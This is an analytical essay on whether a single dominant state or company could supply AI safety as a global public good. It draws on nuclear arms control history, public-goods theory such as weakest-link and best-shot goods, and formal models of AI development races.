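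American dominance mattered most for countries that relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work towards nuclear weapons, and both had much to lose by refusing. This is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that American military power backed the regime. Pressure worked less well on more independent countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea signed but later left.

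Backovsky and Bryson, who want the United States to lead on AI, conclude that neither American leadership nor the institutions could have existed without the other. They stress that the IAEA had about a decade to build expertise before the treaty gave it a much larger job. They also value its independence. In 2003 its director contradicted the American case for war by reporting that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Other countries would have had less reason to admit inspectors from an agency that could never disagree with its most powerful supporter.

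The order of events was therefore nearly the opposite of the one in Aschenbrenner's plan. While it had a nuclear monopoly, the United States offered the Soviet Union a deal, and the Soviets refused. The lasting bargain came two decades later, after the Soviets had built their own arsenal and become a partner in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### Locks for warheads

Rivals could share a narrower safety measure, the permissive action link, without any treaty. It is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Soldiers can hold the weapon or load it onto an aircraft, but they can't arm it until a higher command sends the code. In later versions, too many wrong guesses disable the weapon.

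American laboratories developed locks for nuclear weapons around 1960. Members of Congress had visited NATO bases and found American warheads on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to use locks on its nuclear weapons too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as an authorised one. American officials publicly described the idea in 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites cooperation over these locks as a precedent for making a rival's AI safer.

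This fits Olson's argument about why an actor might provide a shared good alone. Explaining the idea took almost no resources, and the United States stood to gain from it even if no other country contributed. That gain depended on having a rival with weapons worth worrying about, not on American dominance, and in 1946 the Soviet Union had no warheads to lock.

Sharing the details was much harder. The lock interrupts the process that arms the warhead, so explaining exactly where it goes can reveal how the warhead works. A detailed description may also help someone get around the lock. Sharing a lock that works perfectly could still hurt the country that shares it, because a rival that trusts its locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely or keep them more ready to fire. The recipient also has reason to be suspicious, since the supplier could have hidden a way to disable the recipient's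 weapons.

The United States therefore gave different countries different kinds of help:

| Country | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, from the 1960s | Explained the idea of the locks, without handing over designs |
| France, in the 1970s | Commented on French engineers' own designs, so that they could tell which approaches were wrong |
| China, in the 1990s | Refused a request for help with the locks |
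| Russia, in the 1990s | Worked directly with Russian laboratories on guarding and keeping track of nuclear material |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Paid for equipment and training to protect its weapons, but did not supply its own lock technology |

Hostility alone can't explain this pattern. The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks at one of the most dangerous points of the Cold War, yet it refused China when relations with it were considerably better.

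In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of transfers of nuclear safety technology, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation that emphasises the complexity of the technology being shared. An official can explain a simple lock in a speech, and foreign engineers can then build their own. A complex system depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by doing the work and can't easily write down. To pass it on, experts from both countries have to work together closely, and the trust this requires may take years to build.

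RAND similarly concludes that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later. The United States and China have some history of such contact. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of Chinese spying. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but official engagement then broke down again. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, helped organise a meeting of experts there in July 2026 to keep the unofficial conversation going (NTI, 2026).

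The basic idea of the locks became a public good once American officials had described it in a speech, while the detailed engineering remained a private advantage or a club good. Neither protected anyone until the country with the warheads chose to install the locks, and American superiority could not guarantee that it would.

RAND suggests that the United States might avoid technical cooperation with China on AI altogether and focus on incident reporting and ways of managing risk. That would reduce the danger of helping a rival build more capable systems, a danger that is probably greater when safety and capability research overlap. But it would also exclude some of the most useful help.

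### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The first difference is that a trained AI model is a file, which people can copy. A country that steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants and usually years of work. A thief who copies an AI model has it at once, although running it still takes a lot of computing power. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that poor security at American laboratories could let China steal their key methods and erase the American lead.

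Copying also makes the nuclear bargain harder to repeat. A supplier can stop sending reactor fuel to a country that breaks its promises, but a developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't take it back. It would have to offer something it can still withhold, such as advanced chips or access to a model that runs on its own computers.

Inspecting AI is harder too, though how much harder depends on what inspectors are looking for. Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the rest of a country's military. To find out what an AI model is for, they might need its algorithms, training data and the plans for its use, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses across many fields. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an IAEA for AI. They also doubt that a single dominant actor could enforce the rules,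 since AI is spread across many developers and lacks the choke points of technologies that rely on rare materials.

Backovsky and Bryson reply that AI depends on physical things, including data centres, electricity and advanced chips, and that American controls on chip exports already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Both pairs seem partly right. An inspector can count chips or measure a data centre's power use, but can't tell from either whether the computers are working on a translation tool or planning a cyberattack. A hegemon might be able to limit how much computing power others have without knowing what they do with it.

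The United States government also had more control over nuclear technology than any government has over AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and would probably continue even if governments lost interest. Eisenhower could offer American reactor technology because his government controlled access to it. A president who wanted to make a similar offer with AI would need the companies to cooperate, or would have to force them.

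In 1946, people also knew what to fear, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that AI may not provide such a visible example before governments have to act. Its accident risks are also harder to understand, and probably harder to control, than those of nuclear weapons. A dominant state could therefore struggle to persuade other countries that its safety rules are more than a way of keeping them behind.

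Zaidi and Dafoe's last contrast is that additional warheads add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any nuclear attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Aschenbrenner argues in a footnote that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. He uses this to explain why an AI treaty between close rivals would fail. But it also weakens his nuclear precedent, because the limited value of more weapons helped sustain the nuclear order, and a leader in AI might never reach a point where it could safely stop racing.

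## Which AI safety goods could one dominant actor supply?

A dominant state or company can supply some AI safety goods by itself. Others depend on what every capable developer does, so a hegemon can supply them only if it controls the other developers. Similarly, American officials could explain the idea of a warhead lock to the Soviet Union without anyone's permission, but only the Soviet Union could fit locks to its own warheads.

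### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer showed that public goods work very differently depending on how individual contributions combine. Economists had previously assumed that contributions simply add up. He imagined a round island whose residents each build a stretch of the dike around it. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so building any other stretch higher gives no one more protection. Flood protection on the island is a weakest-link good because its level depends on the smallest contribution. The level of a best-shot good depends on the largest single contribution. A vaccine is an example, because if ten laboratories look for one, only one of them needs to find it.

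Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies similar categories to the goods that countries supply to the world. Barrett calls best-shot goods, such as deflecting an asteroid, "single best efforts". Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country with an outbreak can reinfect the rest. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. His categories also include mutual restraint, where countries must refrain from actions such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they only need to pick the same standard.

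The incentive to free-ride depends on the type of good. Suppose two equal laboratories would each gain 8 from a safety method that costs 6 to develop, whichever of them develops it. Either would profit from paying for it alone, but each would gain more if the other paid, so both may wait. Now suppose each gains 8 only if both secure their models, at a cost of 3 each. A laboratory that skips the work loses its own gain, so it has no reason to free-ride if it expects the other to do its part.

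Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their subjects free rode least when the good was of the weakest-link type and most when it was of the best-shot type.

Dominance helps most with best-shot goods. Equals are tempted to leave these to one another, while a dominant actor has nobody else to rely on. It may still try to get others to pay. Anomaly (2009), in a review that shares the title of the book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that leaders would rather other capable countries paid even for goods they could profitably supply alone. Weakest-link goods need a hegemon less, provided that everyone wants the good and can afford a share. If somebody can't or won't contribute, a hegemon can't make up for it by doing more of its own share, just as a rich islander can't make up for a neighbor's low dike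 by raising his own. It has to pay for the weak contributor or force the unwilling one.

### Sorting the safety goods

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply these types to AI. They suggest that a breakthrough in model robustness would be a best-shot good, that basic safety monitoring in every country where AI is developed is a weakest-link good, and that agreed standards for assessing safety need everyone's combined effort. They also distinguish the underlying good, a low risk from AI, from the tools that produce it. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe, but the tools may be secret or scarce.

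The table below extends that sorting to seven safety goods. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

| Safety good | Is it rival? | Can the supplier exclude outsiders? | Its level depends on | What a dominant actor can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No, though the chips and researchers behind it are | No | The best effort | Supply it |
| Evaluation methods | No | Yes, until it publishes them | The best effort | Supply the methods, but test only the models it can reach |
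| Incident reports | No | Yes, by sharing them only with members | The total effort | Report its own incidents |
| Early access to strong models for defenders | Partly, since every user takes up computing time | Yes | The best effort | Supply it, and choose who gets it |
| Secured model weights | No | No | The weakest effort | Secure its own weights |
| Restraint in pace | No | No | The weakest effort among developers near the frontier | Slow the frontier until a rival catches up |
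| Enforcement against reckless developers | No | No | The best effort, if one actor has enough power | Enforce as far as its power reaches |

Published safety research fits hegemonic stability theory best, because a discovery has to be made only once and other developers can then copy it easily. But making the discovery takes resources that could be used for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. However, the knowledge gained from safety research lowers the danger from every later model, so it protects more if the developer does the research early.

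A leading company has a selfish reason to do some safety research, because its own later models benefit, but that doesn't give it a reason to publish the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by AI scientists from several countries, partly addresses this problem. It argues that some safety advances give their owner very little competitive edge, so rivals could share them, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. This seems right for a method that catches a rare failure, but it's less convincing for one that makes a product noticeably more reliable.

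Evaluation methods can be hard to share freely. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare four kinds of work that rivals might share. They think rivals could more easily cooperate on written protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI, such as how much computing power went into training a model, than on evaluations. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may draw on information that governments keep secret. A hegemon would probably publish its harmless tests and share the sensitive ones only with allies, which would make the sensitive tests a club good.

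Incident reporting depends on the total effort of all developers because each knows mostly about its own failures. Even a leader that reported all of its own failures would leave out those at other developers. But it could help establish a common format. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing incident databases rely on news articles, and that a shared definition of an "AI incident" would help countries combine their records. This is coordination in Barrett's sense, because once the largest developer or state has chosen a reasonable format, others lose little by adopting it.

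A dominant actor would find it harder to supply the response to these reports. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) treats readiness for AI emergencies as a public good: many people benefit, but the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby. A serious incident might involve an AI company, a cloud provider, an electricity grid and a regulator, and no single actor has authority over all four. Mengesha proposes a public registry where each would file, in advance, what it would do in a given emergency. Even a dominant company that filed an excellent plan might not know whether the grid operator had one.

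Early access for defenders means letting people who protect computer systems use a strong model before attackers can get one like it. The leader's model matters most here, and the leader decides who uses it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends limiting access to dangerous scientific capabilities to verified users and purposes, but warns that too much secrecy can obstruct independent safety research. Early access is a club good with some public benefits. If a defender fixes a flaw in widely used software, hospitals that run the software become safer even if they never had access to the model. Flaws in software used mainly in countries outside the club may remain unfixed.

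If three companies have equally dangerous models, a thief who wants to copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it up, will try the company with the worst security, so improving security at the best-defended company does little to protect the world. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still agree on general security standards, since a company can follow a common standard without revealing how its own defences work.

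An actor with a wide lead can, on its own, keep frontier model weights from being stolen and slow the pace of development. If nobody else has a comparable model, the leader's weights are the only ones at that level to steal, and its speed sets the speed of the frontier. It can supply both goods alone only until others reach the same level, and it may not want to slow down.

How much a leader can control also depends on whose models people use. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026), Yang argues that nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and stay in known places, whereas most AI risk isn't confined in this way. He points to OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers use many companies' models. Chinese models grew from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Even an American company with the best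 model would then have had no say over how most requests on OpenRouter were handled. However, one marketplace doesn't represent all AI use, and a popular model isn't necessarily dangerous.

### Turning a weakest-link good into a best-shot good

Barrett's list of single best efforts includes peacekeeping and stopping an outbreak of disease at its source. In both cases one strong actor deals with a danger that began somewhere else. Enforcement against reckless AI developers would be similar, and is probably the best argument for a hegemon. An actor with enough power over the others could hold the weakest developer to the hegemon's standard, so one actor's effort would make everyone safer.

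A state can do this by law at home, but abroad it needs to apply pressure and reliably check whether the pressure has worked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign safety agreements while continuing development in classified programmes or through private companies.

A coalition could use access to its market to press other countries to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, threatened countries that stayed outside with trade sanctions once enough others had signed. According to Anomaly, this dealt with free riders and assured members that others would do their part. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others free ride. Anomaly adds that Montreal was much easier because industry had cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals. Safer AI might resemble Montreal if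 it costs only slightly more to build, but giving up the most capable systems altogether would be more like giving up coal and oil.

### An illustration with five developers

To illustrate the weakest-link problem, suppose five developers are building frontier AI. Four are careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The fifth is reckless and has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or about 13.5%.

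| What changes | Joint risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% |
| One careful developer cuts its risk to zero | 12.7% |
| All four careful developers cut their risk to zero | 10% |
| The reckless developer cuts its risk to 1% | 4.9% |
| The reckless developer stops | 3.9% |
| Only a careful developer remains | 1% |
| Only the reckless developer remains | 10% |

A careful developer that achieves perfect safety lowers the joint risk by less than one percentage point. Making the reckless developer as careful as the others lowers it about ten times as much. Safety here is close to a pure weakest-link good, but in a pure case the careful developer's effort would make no difference.

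The benefit of a best-shot good also depends on who adopts it. Suppose the leader discovers and publishes a method that halves the risk of any developer that uses it. If all five adopt it, the joint risk falls to 6.9%. If the reckless developer does not, the risk falls only to 11.8%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to get people to adopt good practice, and that some kinds of incident may persist even though established methods could prevent them.

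In the last two rows, one developer alone is less dangerous than all five together, even if it's the reckless one. But most of the reduction in risk doesn't require a monopoly. Stopping the reckless developer and leaving the other four brings the risk down to 3.9%. A monopoly does better only if the surviving developer is likely to be careful. If the reckless one survives with probability *p*, the expected risk is 1% + 9% × *p*, which is below 3.9% only if *p* is under about a third. A developer that skips safety work may also move faster, so *p* could easily be higher.

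The example also assumes that a sole developer would be no more dangerous than it was as one of five, but it might do the work of all five. If that work carries five independent chances of disaster, the risk is 4.9% for a careful monopolist and 41% for a reckless one. A monopolist might, however, take more care than before because it has no competitors. People who favour a large lead are counting on this, and the example leaves it out.

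### When safety work also advances capability

Publishing safety research is often risky for the actor that publishes it, because the same research may help a rival build a more powerful system. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". The table doesn't account for this risk.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to say something harmful and also much more useful as a product.

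Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a published method makes any given model 20% less dangerous but also lets other developers build stronger models that carry 30% more risk. The risk is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it would have been without publication, or 4% higher. Even if publication lowered the risk overall, a government might block it because a rival would gain military capability.

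Blomquist and colleagues list kinds of safety work that developers can separate from capability, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. They list other work as entangled with capability, including technical research on making advanced AI pursue the intended goals, ways of supervising very capable systems, and improvements in reliability. The division isn't very stable, since evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, depending on whether they need sophisticated AI reasoning. The paper also treats interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as entangled in one place and separable in another.

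Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability tests. They gave each of several dozen models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked whether the models with the highest scores also did best on tests described as measuring safety. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues regard anything below 40% as low. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the increase as progress on safety.

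Both tests measure which answers people like, and people can like an unsafe answer. High correlations with capability are good evidence against using such tests to measure safety, but they don't show that most safety research speeds up capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using other software), found that capability and safety improve only partly together. Training for safe behaviour reduced the agents' vulnerabilities by considerably more than greater capability alone would predict.

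A hegemon could therefore give away the part of safety work that is separable from general capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a safety fund that would estimate how closely each project's results track general capability and pay only for projects below a set limit. The limit should be stricter when safety lags further behind capability, because any leakage into capability then does more harm. This rule depends on good measurements, and Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety tests would be separate from capability.

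The overlap between safety and capabilities research affects a hegemon's willingness to share safety work more than its ability. The leader probably has the most valuable safety research because it works with the most capable models, but it also has the most to lose if a competitor learns from that research. Publishing would be a real risk for a company only a few weeks ahead, while one with a two-year lead could release its older methods with little risk. By then, however, those methods might not suit the newest systems. In either case, some safety research that looks like a public good would be shared only with allies or not at all.

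### A hegemon that is also the main source of danger

Kindleberger's stabiliser was supposed to contain trouble that mostly started elsewhere, such as a bank failure in Vienna. Large economies do cause crises of their own, but lending in a panic doesn't make them more likely to do so. An AI hegemon would hold the most capable systems, and if dangerous accidents come mainly from those systems, they are most likely to begin in its own laboratories. Its contribution to safety would then largely be to refrain from things it could do and might profit from.

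In an early essay on safe superintelligence as a global public good, the research group AI Impacts (2016) divided the problem using Barrett's categories. The technical task of making a superintelligence safe is a single best effort. Without a race, some government would probably make a serious attempt out of self-interest. Ensuring that nobody captures the benefits for one country or one group of political allies requires mutual restraint. Barrett regards enforcement as a problem for mutual restraint but not usually for single best efforts.

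A country can excel at the technical task but be untrustworthy about sharing the benefits, and its technical success makes that problem more urgent. AI Impacts expected other countries to see any country developing superintelligence as a serious security threat, and thought their fear could start a race that put speed before safety. The essay assumes that governments would be in charge, but companies were developing AI without government control in 2016 and mostly still are. Even so, a company with such a system would be hardly less frightening, and foreign governments would suspect its home government of having access.

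Selfishness can also make a dominant actor too tolerant of risk, even if it wants to avoid catastrophe. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion that could spend $20 billion to remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy it. The company would save an expected $10 billion, which is less than the measure costs. If the disaster would cost the company's home country $10 trillion, the country would save an expected $100 billion, so its government has good reason to pay for the measure or require it. If the measure cost $200 billion instead, the government would refuse too. If the disaster would cost the whole world $50 trillion, humanity would save an expected $500 billion and would want the measure taken at either price.

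Olson calls a group privileged when one member gains enough from a good to pay for it alone. The state gains enough at the lower price, but the company doesn't at either price. This is a reason to prefer a state to a company as hegemon, at least for expensive precautions. It's also a reason to expect even a well-meaning state to do less than the rest of the world would choose.

Blomquist and colleagues worry that if calling AI safety a global public good makes it everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid blame. They want broad cooperation that still holds these actors accountable. They accept that a great power may act as Olson's large contributor, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests, but add that uncoordinated decisions by great powers may also intensify the AI race and offset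 some of the benefit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* favours coalitions on the grounds that AI risks are global and that single companies or countries are often badly placed to deal with them. A coalition has one clear advantage over a lone hegemon, which is that its members could inspect one another's systems. Only outsiders could inspect a lone hegemon's systems, and it would have the power to refuse them access.

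AI Impacts suggested that a taboo might restrain even the strongest countries, as it has with nuclear weapons. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even against opponents that had none. But AI has had no event like Hiroshima to establish how dangerous it is, and a government that expected to control a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to believe those who think the risk is low.

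## Does a larger lead make a developer more careful?

People who want one country or company far ahead usually argue that a lead gives its holder time to work on safety. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that keeping superintelligence under control may require slowing down at critical moments. His examples are delaying six months during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would be rapidly improving AI, and moving a large share of computing power to safety research. A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead still eighteen months ahead of a rival that kept going, but would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

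By that arithmetic, a country with a wide lead can wait without falling behind, but it may not choose to. Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive if progress is fast enough. Each month would then matter a great deal, and a government unsure how far ahead it is may prefer not to give any up.

Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models of this choice to work out what has to be true for a lead to make a developer more careful, though no model can predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do.

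### The basic race model

Many of the later models extend or respond to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

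A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up:

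*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The formula comes from comparing the runner-up's two options, overtaking the leader or letting it win. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ / *e*. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

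Here are two cases with an enmity of 0.8:

| | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Leader's safety level | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chance of disaster | 75% | 25% |
| Runner-up's payoff from overtaking | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In this model, a larger lead makes the leader much more careful. With a gap of 0.8 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

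Lower enmity makes the leader safer, as a larger gap does. If enmity in the narrow case fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety would double to 0.5, just as it would if the gap doubled. A country that doubled its lead in a way that also doubled its rival's enmity would gain no safety.

A gap of 1 is the ground a team could make up by dropping all its precautions, so the value of a lead in months also depends on how much time the precautions take. If enmity is 1 and dropping every precaution would save a year, a two-month lead is a gap of about 0.17, which means an 83% chance of disaster, and a two-year lead is enough for total safety. But if dropping them all saved only two months, a two-month lead would be enough too. Aschenbrenner's contrast between two months and two years therefore assumes that the necessary precautions take a long time.

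The model is less informative about leads so wide that nobody can catch up. Its teams gain nothing from speed except beating the others, so a team with no serious rival is perfectly safe by assumption. A real company with no serious rival would still want revenue, which is a reason to hurry.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random, under different assumptions about what the teams know. The figures below come from their formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 3 and an enmity of 1.

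| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does information about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, even a very capable leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close. Public knowledge reassures a leader who is far ahead, but in this example the added danger in close races outweighs that benefit on average.

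There are exceptions. For teams with low enmity and low capability, public information can be safer than private information. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities ran from 0 to 10 instead, the risk would fall from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

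### Merging the leading projects

A country's lead doesn't necessarily give its companies time to slow down. Suppose the best American company is two years ahead of the best Chinese one but only a month ahead of another American company. It can't pause for six months without falling behind its American rival. One proposed remedy is to merge the leading Western projects. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

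Their formula gives some idea of the benefit in an example where two American companies have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.9, a Chinese company has a capability of 1.4, and enmity is 0.8.

| | Gap to the nearest rival | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| The American companies merge, with a capability of 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| They merge, and enmity rises to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
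| They merge badly, and their capability falls to 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Merging helps in every row, even when the merged project is slower than either company was alone. But the model holds the Chinese company's capability constant, and a merger that looks like a national AI project might lead the Chinese government to spend far more. The merged project would also have no domestic competitor with the expertise to notice its mistakes.

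A government could get part of the benefit without a merger by imposing the same precautions on all its companies. No company would then fall behind its domestic competitors by being careful, although it could still fall behind foreign ones.

### Luck, and leaders who don't know they are leading

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. But better performance only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is:

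chance of winning = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' performance levels, *m* is decisiveness, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than the other's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5, and 98% if it is 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case, where *m* is infinite.

Luck makes a lead less secure, but it also gives developers less reason to cut corners, since a small gain in speed no longer decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less to who wins. They suggest that races become more decisive towards the end, once researchers know what works. Unless a lead is very wide, it may therefore encourage the least caution just when the technology is about to become dangerous.

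Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In the main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a state that knows it is far behind is less tempted to gamble, and a state that is slightly ahead has less to gain from cutting corners.

Their history of long-range missiles shows what can happen when a leader doesn't know it is leading. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans weren't in a position to use their lead for restraint because they thought they were losing. (The missile count measures how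 fast they armed rather than how careless they were, so it's only loosely a test of the model.)

The same problem could arise in AI if a developer compares its own unreleased models with rumours about a rival's. To avoid this, the developer would need either a lead wide enough to be obvious or reliable information about the rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by testing its own dangerous version. Each state's precautions then protect it less, so both states take fewer, even if the leader would like to be careful.

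### A capable rival that is falling behind

A leader's rivals also respond to its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which the state behind always has some chance of winning if it takes enough risk.

In the model, two states gradually pass through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, it can use the technology with no risk of disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets minus the level of enmity, but both get −1 if either causes a disaster.

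In one of their examples, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying a version one step below that carries a 1% risk. A laggard at the lowest level can build only one version, so it must accept the 11% risk or wait. If it catches up with a leader at the middle level, it can deploy a version as powerful as that one at a 1% risk. A laggard that is desperate to win may therefore be much more dangerous than it would be in a tie.

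Whether a close race or a clear lead is safer then depends on the laggard:

- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance, it waits. The lead makes the race safer.
- If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, it gambles. The race becomes safer if it catches up.

A leader facing a reckless laggard may take more risk itself to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. A lead can thus make even the leader less careful, contrary to the lead-as-time argument.

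*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that falling behind makes people take risks. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. Playing a simplified game is very different from running a laboratory or a country, but the result counts against assuming that a laggard will accept defeat.

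Aschenbrenner's two-year lead might be wide enough to make the laggard give up, and Stafford and colleagues find that overall risk is often lowest when the laggard has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. But a country in a close race can't build such a lead immediately. Until it does, it may be only moderately ahead of a hostile and capable rival, which is the most dangerous position in this model.

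### Do developers spend cheaper safety on speed?

A leader with time to spare might use it to find better safety methods and share them. One objection, discussed earlier, is that some safety research also makes AI more capable. Stafford and colleagues argue that even research with no effect on capability can tempt people to use a technology more aggressively by making it safer. Economists call this risk compensation.

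Suppose a developer can release a modest system with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% risk. It values the extra power enough to accept 15 more percentage points of risk, but not 18, so it releases the modest system. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful system to 12%. The developer switches, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 12%. If the researchers had cut the risk of the powerful system to 1%, everyone would have been safer.

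Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in a race with fairly low enmity. When the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither the leader nor the laggard will deploy anything while there is a gap between them. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but below 17% both always deploy the most powerful version they can build. A safety improvement that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would eventually bring the overall risk back down.

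Risk compensation is a smaller problem between bitter enemies. They may already be willing to deploy their most powerful systems, so making those systems safer lowers the risk. Small safety advances can therefore do more good in a hostile race than in a friendlier one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it substantially reduces the risk. But it would be hard to know when a rival was close to deciding to deploy its most powerful systems.

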